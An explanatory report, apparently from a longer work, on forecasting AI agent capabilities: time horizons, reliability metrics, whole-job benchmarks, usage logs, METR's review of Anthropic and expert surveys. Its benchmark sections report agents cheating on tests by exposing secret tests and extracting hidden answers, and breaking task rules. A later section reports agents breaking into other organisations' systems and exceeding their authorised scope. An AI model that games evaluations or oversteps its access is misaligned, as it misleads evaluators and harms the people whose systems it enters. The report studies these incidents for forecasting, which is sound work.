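A rising hazard could mean that mistakes accumulate, or that as tasks get longer, their difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time they take a person. Telling these explanations apart would require versions of the same task at several lengths. The result also disappeared on METR's newer suite when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote and checked the code, though Zhao says he checked the proofs and results himself.

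The remaining explanation is that the fitted curve itself makes the 80% horizon too short. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. METR's logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so including them in the fit flattens the whole curve. This lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon.

METR showed the size of this effect in March by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded in every attempt at a task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.2. Fitting other reasonable curves also raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, and METR thinks that errors in the human working times probably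 bias the 80% horizons downwards too.

That accounts for a large part of the mismatch, and it is a more ordinary explanation than a change in how agents fail. Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) argues that differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length also matter, and that they put METR's 80% horizons off by an order of magnitude. His model separates the success rate on a typical task of a given length from the average over all tasks of that length, which METR's curve describes. Someone who assigns an agent whatever work arrives needs the average, but someone who knows the task is ordinary for its kind could use the typical-task rate.

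Forecasters who predict an 80% horizon, as some expert panels do, should therefore specify both the curve and the test suite. If a different curve doubles the horizon, the difference is equivalent to about four months of progress at recent rates.

Forecasters have hardly any firm figure to predict for 99% reliability, because estimates vary widely with the curve used. From Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, and a Weibull curve with c at 0.6 gives about 15 seconds. Ord notes that the Weibull and METR's logistic curve fit the data almost equally well, yet the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

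*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats task length as a difficulty rating, like the strength of a chess opponent, without assuming that a long task is a chain of short ones. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of h hours completes a task of t hours with probability h/(h + t). Its 80% horizon is then a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is almost exactly what METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The chain assumption fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results about equally well, so success rates alone can't establish that agents fail because one bad step ruins the whole task.

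### Reliability as more than repeated success

An agent that succeeds nine times in ten may still be hard to rely on if it can't tell which attempt went wrong, or if the tenth attempt deletes a database. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, adapt four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency:** repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts.
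- **Robustness:** the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, data arrives in another format or a user phrases the request differently.
- **Predictability:** the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and is higher when it is right than when it is wrong.
- **Safety:** the agent seldom breaks rules, and does little harm when it does.

The researchers split these dimensions into twelve metrics and tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires general assistants to browse the web and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Each model attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

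The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. This keeps consistency separate from accuracy, but it also means the score can fall as an agent improves. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50% and then to 90%, its consistency goes from 0.64 to 0 and back to 0.64.

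The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a high average.

One study found that reliability rose far less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

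Progress was uneven across the other dimensions. Most models handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded. Recent models' confidence matched their average success rate more closely than earlier models' did. But on GAIA they were no better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, and some of the newest were worse. The latest models broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, though the most common violation was still getting an amount of money wrong.

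How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scoring. Both accuracy and the overall reliability score run from 0 to 1, but a gain of 0.1 on one isn't equivalent to the same gain on the other, and the researchers acknowledge that their choice of metrics and weights is subjective. They also used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. The finding that agents often fail to repeat their successes is more robust because it doesn't depend on the weights.

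### Tests that resemble a whole job

Whole-job benchmarks try to judge agents the way a customer would judge a hired professional. The customer usually wants a finished piece of work, and one serious error may make it worthless.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety introduced in October 2025, tests agents on projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. All the agents in that first test predate Claude Opus 4.5, so the figure is a baseline for later results.

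In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark that covers eleven fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12%. They chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most money and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance, so the score does not estimate the share of all jobs that agents can do.

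Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish report on the test, lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 12%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Agents had up to eight hours for each task and worked in realistic settings. In the finance tasks, for example, they had to find the relevant information among thousands of files.

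Opus 5.5 cost an average of $51.41 per task and Gemini 4 Carbon $16.29. Dividing these costs by the models' success rates gives about $430 and $150 per successful task. Either would be cheap for a substantial piece of expert work if someone could identify the one success in eight or nine attempts without redoing the work.

The ranking depends on which fields are included. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters, which make a model refuse certain requests, lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra comes first. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns more generally that rankings of agents vary with the sample of tasks and with the judge. It recommends analysing how much of an agent's apparent lead comes from being better overall and how much from suiting particular tasks.

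No model completed any of GDPx's legal tasks, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Two weeks later, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as many legal assignments as Claude Fable 5.2 on another benchmark. These results can both be true, because GPT-6.2 Astra is a newer model, the assignments differ, and a twofold difference could mean pass rates of 4% and 2% or of 80% and 40%.

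Fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI developers wrote GDPx's tasks, so the task writers have a commercial interest in finding work that models still can't do. This gives outsiders a reason to want to inspect the tasks, though it doesn't make the tasks unfair.

### Full completion and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether agents can carry out work in ordinary computer software. One model fully completed 20.6% of the tasks in June 2026, and a few months later another model scored 72.6% with partial credit. These scores can't be compared directly, because partial credit can make a score much higher. If each task had ten parts, and an agent got each part right 85% of the time independently of the others, it would score 85% with partial credit and about 20% for full completion.

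Partial credit helps researchers measure progress before agents can finish any task. It may also matter to employers if an employee can easily complete the agent's unfinished work. But forecasts about agents working alone should use the stricter score, which counts only completed tasks.

Agents also started far behind in computer use. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. An agent with a ten-hour horizon on software tasks would therefore have had a horizon of 6 to 15 minutes on visual computer use.

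Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments, also has a partial-credit measure. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on it by 5.5 percentage points. IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model was used. If Fable had averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, counting the other nine as complete failures would lower its score by 3.7 points, and counting them as complete successes would raise it by 3.7. Astra would still lead, by anywhere from 1.8 to 9.2 points.

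### Research as a test

Research is harder to grade than a spreadsheet. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

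Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may favor their own approach to a question, though they also know better than anyone what a good answer would look like. The result also matches METR's experience that newer models are far better at carrying out technical work than at designing a useful evaluation.

Most benchmarks don't come this close to a real job. For *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks, using a language model whose judgements experts had validated. They looked for benchmarks that report cost and fairness and whose tasks are realistic, depend on one another like the steps of an office procedure, and either occur in public administration or face the same legal requirements. No benchmark met all of these criteria.

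The criterion about dependence matters outside government too. A benchmark might show that an agent succeeds 90% of the time at assessing an application and 90% of the time at writing a decision letter. If the letter relies on the assessment, the agent may get both right only 81% of the time, and a test that scores the tasks separately won't show this.

### The scaffold's share of a score

The software around a model, called a scaffold, can change a result as much as a new generation of models can. ARC-AGI-3 puts agents in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules they have to work out. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context during a long session.

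The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, since they all use the same scaffold. The 99.9% is closer to what the model can do with software its developer has adapted to it. If a forecaster added the higher score to a trend line of standard scores, the line would show a jump that didn't come from any change in the model.

GDPx instead runs each model in its developer's own scaffold where possible, such as Claude Code for Opus 5.5 and Codex for GPT-6 Astra, so it compares products rather than models alone. If Claude Code improves while the model stays the same, Opus 5.5 could score higher in the next edition. That score would be correct for a buyer, but someone studying models could mistake it for an improvement in the model.

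### Broken tests and broken rules

Errors in a benchmark can make good agents fail. OpenAI has audited both SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems described in the previous section, and SWE-bench Pro. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, it examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a programmer who fixed every bug properly might score as low as 84%.

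The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which pushes scores in the other direction. The two faults partly cancel out, so a plausible score is not evidence that a benchmark is sound. OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

The original τ-bench had similar problems. An earlier review found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Agents were significantly more accurate on those than on the full set. Their confidence also matched their results better, because an agent that correctly reports solving a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

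Showing that a model was exposed to a benchmark's tasks in training is harder than showing that an answer key is wrong. When METR removed the publicly available tasks from its suite, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects Opus 4.6 is just good at the few optimisation problems that accounted for the drop.

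Scores can also be too high when agents cheat. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) caught the model hiding code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than it had with any other public model tested on the same scaffold, though it believes the wording of a scaffold's instructions can affect the rate.

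In GDPx's alignment tests, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, Tamindir reports. A benchmark that records only whether the agent reached the goal would count many of these runs as successes, but an employer who had set the rules for legal reasons would not.

Known errors in a test limit the scores that a forecast can sensibly predict. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, contain mistakes, and Lee points out that a model could hardly score much above 93% without cheating. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. A forecast of 97% would have been wrong however good the models became, and it would also be a mistake to read the plateau as a limit of the technology.

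## Records of agents in real use

AI companies have started to publish records of how agents perform at work, where people give them whatever they need done rather than tasks chosen for a benchmark because somebody can grade them. These records are closer than test scores to what an employer wants to know, but they are harder to interpret because the tasks, the tools and the users all change from month to month.

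### Success on a company's own tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, released in September 2026, contains unusually detailed records of agents in real use. OpenAI reports that it used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks its research staff gave them between January and July. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

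Success rates generally rose over those months for tasks of several lengths. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, whereas METR's horizons measure only what agents achieve without help. If agents succeeded at 60% of these longer tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% of them alone.

OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent could have this capability and still fail often at much shorter tasks.

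The usage records are less ambiguous, though they measure effort rather than results. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still counts as a full day in that figure. High-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output.

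There are some signs that agents replaced help from colleagues. Researchers posted less often in one of the main channels for technical support, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because attendance had fallen.

Google published a similar chart, covering a single period, with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and OpenAI followed in November with a longer series and a revised method. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses both companies' data to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam allowed for errors in the agents' tools and for researchers giving agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks.

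### Why the logs and the benchmarks disagree

Naam compares these figures with predictions based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR had tested, a gain of about five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Extending this rule to newer models gives horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times its 16 minutes) and six hours for Google (41 times its nine minutes).

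That gap is large, though part of it comes from comparing real work with an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is Claude Mythos Preview's four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's.

Differences in working speed could explain another part of the gaps, since METR timed engineers who were new to the code. If OpenAI's and Google's time estimates are for experts who work ten times as fast, correcting for this would shrink the gaps from factors of 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. If experts are only three times as fast, factors of 11 and 14 would remain. But OpenAI describes its estimate only as the time "a human" would take. If the classifier's estimates are for an ordinary programmer, the correction would be smaller or unnecessary.

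Ambiguous requests have a large effect on an 80% horizon. If 10% of the tasks of every length are impossible as written, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. In Ord's model, where the chance of failure per minute is constant, this cuts the agent's measured horizon almost in half. If 15% are impossible, the horizon falls by nearly three quarters, and if more than 20% are, the agent can't reach 80% at any length. Naam has already adjusted OpenAI's figure for this and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

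An employer may have reason to count tasks with unclear instructions when judging an agent. Colleagues often give each other unclear instructions, and a good employee asks what they meant. An agent that guesses wrongly has failed at something the job requires, even if no benchmark would include the task.

The choice of tasks affects both benchmarks and company logs. Benchmarks favour clear-cut work, as Naam points out, while the tasks in company logs change because people delegate different work as agents improve. Suppose researchers at first give an agent only routine one-hour tasks, and it succeeds at 80% of them. Six months later it succeeds at 90% of the routine tasks and 60% of much harder one-hour tasks, which it would seldom have managed before. If the researchers now give it equal numbers of each, its success rate on one-hour tasks drops to 75%, although it has improved at both kinds.

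OpenAI reports that its researchers began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length corrects for only part of that change, since tasks within a group may also have become harder.

This matters most for Naam's other claim, that the gap is growing. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, or about five doublings, and both horizons doubled every four months, real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months. Forecasted capabilities would arrive later, but at the same rate. However, Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If the horizon in real work doubled only every eight months, for example, while the benchmark horizon still doubled every four, a 33-fold gap would grow to 93-fold in a year.

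Naam is probably right that the ordinary research tasks one can safely leave to an agent are much shorter than its benchmark horizon. His evidence on the growth rate is weaker because it covers only a few months at one company, during which the mix of tasks was changing.

The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components are becoming automated, but people remain involved. Google's own conclusion was therefore closer to Naam's than to the benchmark trend.

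Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that the model helped cut the resources needed by quantum algorithms by 40% compared with a published baseline, and that its agents are helping to translate programs of more than 800,000 lines into another programming language. Google chose these examples, so they show what the model can do but not how often it succeeds, and they are consistent with an 80% horizon of nine minutes.

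### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic has published less about individual tasks than OpenAI, but it allowed METR to examine far more of its internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held around fifteen interviews and looked at internal benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

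METR published the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. METR estimates that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's description of this as Anthropic making as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

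According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable ways of analysing the scores widen the range of ratios to 1.1–2.9. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

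The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Infobae (2026) notes that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had previously given in its Haiku 5.5 documentation because METR's includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

Lewis's objection to capability scales applies here too. The ratio is meaningful only if a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at any level. Without that assumption, we can still conclude that the models improved quickly, but not that the rate of progress doubled.

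METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the present acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the speed-up from AI alone is about 1.7 times. Using the all-developer ratio of 1.4 instead, it is only about 1.3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training didn't cause the acceleration, though it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding and METR's may both be right, since a company can hire more researchers or run more experiments without speeding up the growth of its training computing.

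Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal internal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people had put little effort into them and because one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

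METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in May when reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report. It criticised a staff survey for its sample size and question framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. The newsletter thezvi quotes METR as saying that its full report ran to about 100 pages and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR.

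His second reason has some merit, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to anyone doing it. But because of the redactions, the public can see only the benchmark ratio and METR's judgement, and METR's staff disagreed with each other on some points. For a reader who trusts METR, "about twice as fast" is an informed estimate, while the 80% warrants more caution.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months. It wasn't confident of this, since its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as more data arrived. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

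### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of research work that AI does, not the speed of progress. By Anthropic's own count, Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

A rise from 1% to 26% in six months need not mean that research progress doubled. Even if the index measured shares of working time and, generously, Claude did its 26% instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before. The work would then take 74% of the original time, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

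Most of the speed-up would then have to come from help with work that people still lead. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI mainly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions so far. A forecaster who watches only the index could therefore miss much of AI's effect on research.

The amount of code written is a poor measure of productivity. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

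### Experiments and records from software developers

Randomised trials can separate the effect of AI from other changes. In early 2025, METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The models are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. However, the gap between the developers' estimates and their measured speed is still a good reason to distrust staff polls.

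Unlike the earlier trial, METR's follow-up, *Progress Report* (2026), presents data suggesting that more recent models make developers materially faster. But METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, because some developers refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. They expected AI to speed that work up and didn't want to risk having to do it by hand.

A developer might have ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. With AI, seven take 55 minutes and three take 20. If the developer enters only the seven that take 55 minutes in the trial, the researchers measure a time saving of 8%, although the saving across all ten is 26%.

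Developers also began to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task misleading. For example, a developer might work on three tasks side by side and finish them all in 90 minutes, when each would take an hour by hand. A trial that timed each task separately would record a 50% slowdown, although the developer did three hours' work in half the time.

Records of what developers produce avoid the problem of timing. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that other developers normally review before accepting it. The number of pull requests doesn't show whether the changes were as large or as useful as before.

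Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article on their research, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

One plausible explanation is that writing code is only part of releasing software. If coding took up 36% of the work and became 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by only 30%, because testing, review and deciding what to build would take as long as before. The flat downloads suggest another limit, since users have only so much need for new software and time to try it.

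The table sets these results beside those from Anthropic.

| Measure | People or models covered | Multiple of the comparison level |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported productivity | Anthropic staff using its best internal model | About 12 |
| Code merged per day | Typical Anthropic engineer | 8 |
| Coding activity | Developers studied by Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Up to 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 802 developers studied by He and colleagues | 2.09 |
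| Rate of benchmark progress | Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| Software releases | Developers studied by Demirer, Musolff and Yang | 1.3 |

The studies cover different people and periods, so the order of the rows doesn't trace a single process. But at Anthropic, and in the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, the amount of work people do rises by a considerably larger multiple than the result they want from it. A forecaster who takes "eight times as much code" to mean "eight times as fast" would badly misjudge when the next milestone will arrive.

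### What adoption surveys count

Adoption surveys differ in whom they cover and what they count. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The 2025 edition described agents as systems built on foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) that can act in the real world and plan and carry out several steps of a workflow. That is fairly close to this report's definition, but respondents had to decide for themselves which of their products fit McKinsey's description.

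But the share of McKinsey's respondents who reported any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. Some companies may have started using agents too recently to see a return, or may have spent the savings on the agents. A large company would also find it hard to trace a small gain in profit to one kind of software.

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses of all sizes, most of which are small. The share that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. The question is about AI in general, so a bakery whose owner uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts. The 22% therefore doesn't measure the share of firms with agents, and it can't show whether a forecast about firms that let agents act without an employee's approval was right.

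McKinsey's 40% and the Census Bureau's 22% are therefore compatible, even though agents are only one kind of AI. Large companies have more departments where somebody might try an agent, and they are a tiny minority of all firms. A survey that weights each firm by its number of employees might be better for estimating how many people work alongside agents.

Gartner's figure is lower than McKinsey's. *Yes the hype may burst, the future though is agentic* (dselz, 2026) reports that 17% of organisations in Gartner's survey had deployed AI agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years. The post, whose author advises a company that installs agents, doesn't identify the organisations surveyed or give Gartner's definition of an agent. KPMG's figure for the third quarter of 2025 was 42%. Deployment can hardly have fallen by more than half since then, so the two firms must have surveyed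 different groups or counted different things.

The 60% figure also reflects intentions. Managers who plan to deploy agents may run out of money or change their minds. Their existing software supplier may also add an "agent" to a product they already use, which would fulfil the expectation without much change in how anyone works.

Surveys of managers can miss agents too. dselz describes a security firm that searched for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can install themselves, and found staff using it at 22% of the firm's client organisations. A manager who hadn't approved the software might truthfully report that their organisation hadn't deployed agents. But an organisation counts towards the 22% even if only one employee used OpenClaw, so the figure is a poor measure of how much work the agents did.

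The same post describes a deployment at a Swiss building technology group that receives more than 300,000 service emails a year. For one queue, an agent sorts the messages, looks up each case and drafts a reply, and a person reads every draft before sending it. This could be a useful product with little autonomy. If a programmer fixed the order of the steps, it may not be an agent under the tools-in-a-loop definition.

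### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

Gartner also predicts that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Hironori Hayashi, an analyst at its Japanese branch, repeated the forecast at a conference on 26 August 2026. According to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026), he attributed the cancellations to rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk control.

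Hayashi warned that suppliers are moving from fixed fees to charges based on use, which can make an agent much more expensive than its buyer expected. He recommended using agents for work valuable enough to guarantee a return, where the company understands and can tolerate the effects of a malfunction. He also advised running them in an environment isolated from live systems, with backups of the data.

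The forecast has a threshold and a date, but it would be difficult to check. Someone checking it would need a definition of a project, a rule for whether replacing the software but keeping the aim counts as cancellation, and a list of projects, which no outsider has. Readers also can't tell whether 40% would be unusually bad without the cancellation rate for ordinary software projects.

A high cancellation rate wouldn't imply low adoption. If each company started three projects, and each project had an independent 40% chance of cancellation, about 94% of companies would keep at least one (1 − 0.4³). Gartner could therefore be right both that most organisations will soon have agents and that a large share of projects will fail.

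### Agents that exceed their instructions

Recent events supported Hayashi's concern about control. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Neither their instructions nor the barriers around them stopped the agents, which did much more harm than they would have by failing at their tasks.

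Such incidents don't give a failure rate, because calculating one also requires the number of comparable runs in which agents stayed within their limits. But the harm from a single break-in could outweigh the value of thousands of completed tasks.

After discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system, restored it with more restrictions, and paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release. In August it further restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. The following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed, but researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

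Forecasters should distinguish a delay to one model from a slowdown in research as a whole. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A forecaster could have been right about what OpenAI's agents would be able to do by October but wrong about what customers could buy that month.

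## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Test results and usage records describe existing agents, so predicting when agents will reach a milestone requires someone to judge how quickly they will improve. Surveys collect that judgement from many people. Three long-running projects have asked large groups about AI milestones, though they differ in whom they ask and how often.

### Who answers and how the answers are combined

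Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answer new questions about once a month. They include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute puts the same questions to about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been keen participants in earlier studies, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population. It usually reports a separate median for each group. Panellists also explain their forecasts, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.7 million words of these explanations.

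The Expert Survey on Progress in AI reaches more researchers but less often. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team writes to everyone it can find who recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and pays them to respond. Each respondent sees a random selection of the questions, so the team can compare different wordings of the same question. To combine answers about dates, the team has fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The headline year is when the average reaches 50%.

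For the latest round, in December 2024, the team invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It removed responses from people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. The results came out in September 2026.

On Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time, rather than in set rounds. The site shows a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. About 1,800 people have answered its question about the first "weakly general AI".

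### Forecasts close to agents

The LEAP questions most closely related to agents come from the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Two of them were about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that an agent completes successfully 80% of the time.

| Group | Median 80% horizon expected at the end of 2026 | Median year for an 80% horizon of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
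| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, so all three groups expected it to at least double by December. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast and less than half an hour below the other two groups' medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

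The experts' two medians are hard to reconcile. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December implies a doubling about every seven months, but reaching eight hours by the middle of 2030 would then take a doubling only about every three years. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling time of about 15 months after 2026, and the public's imply about seven years.

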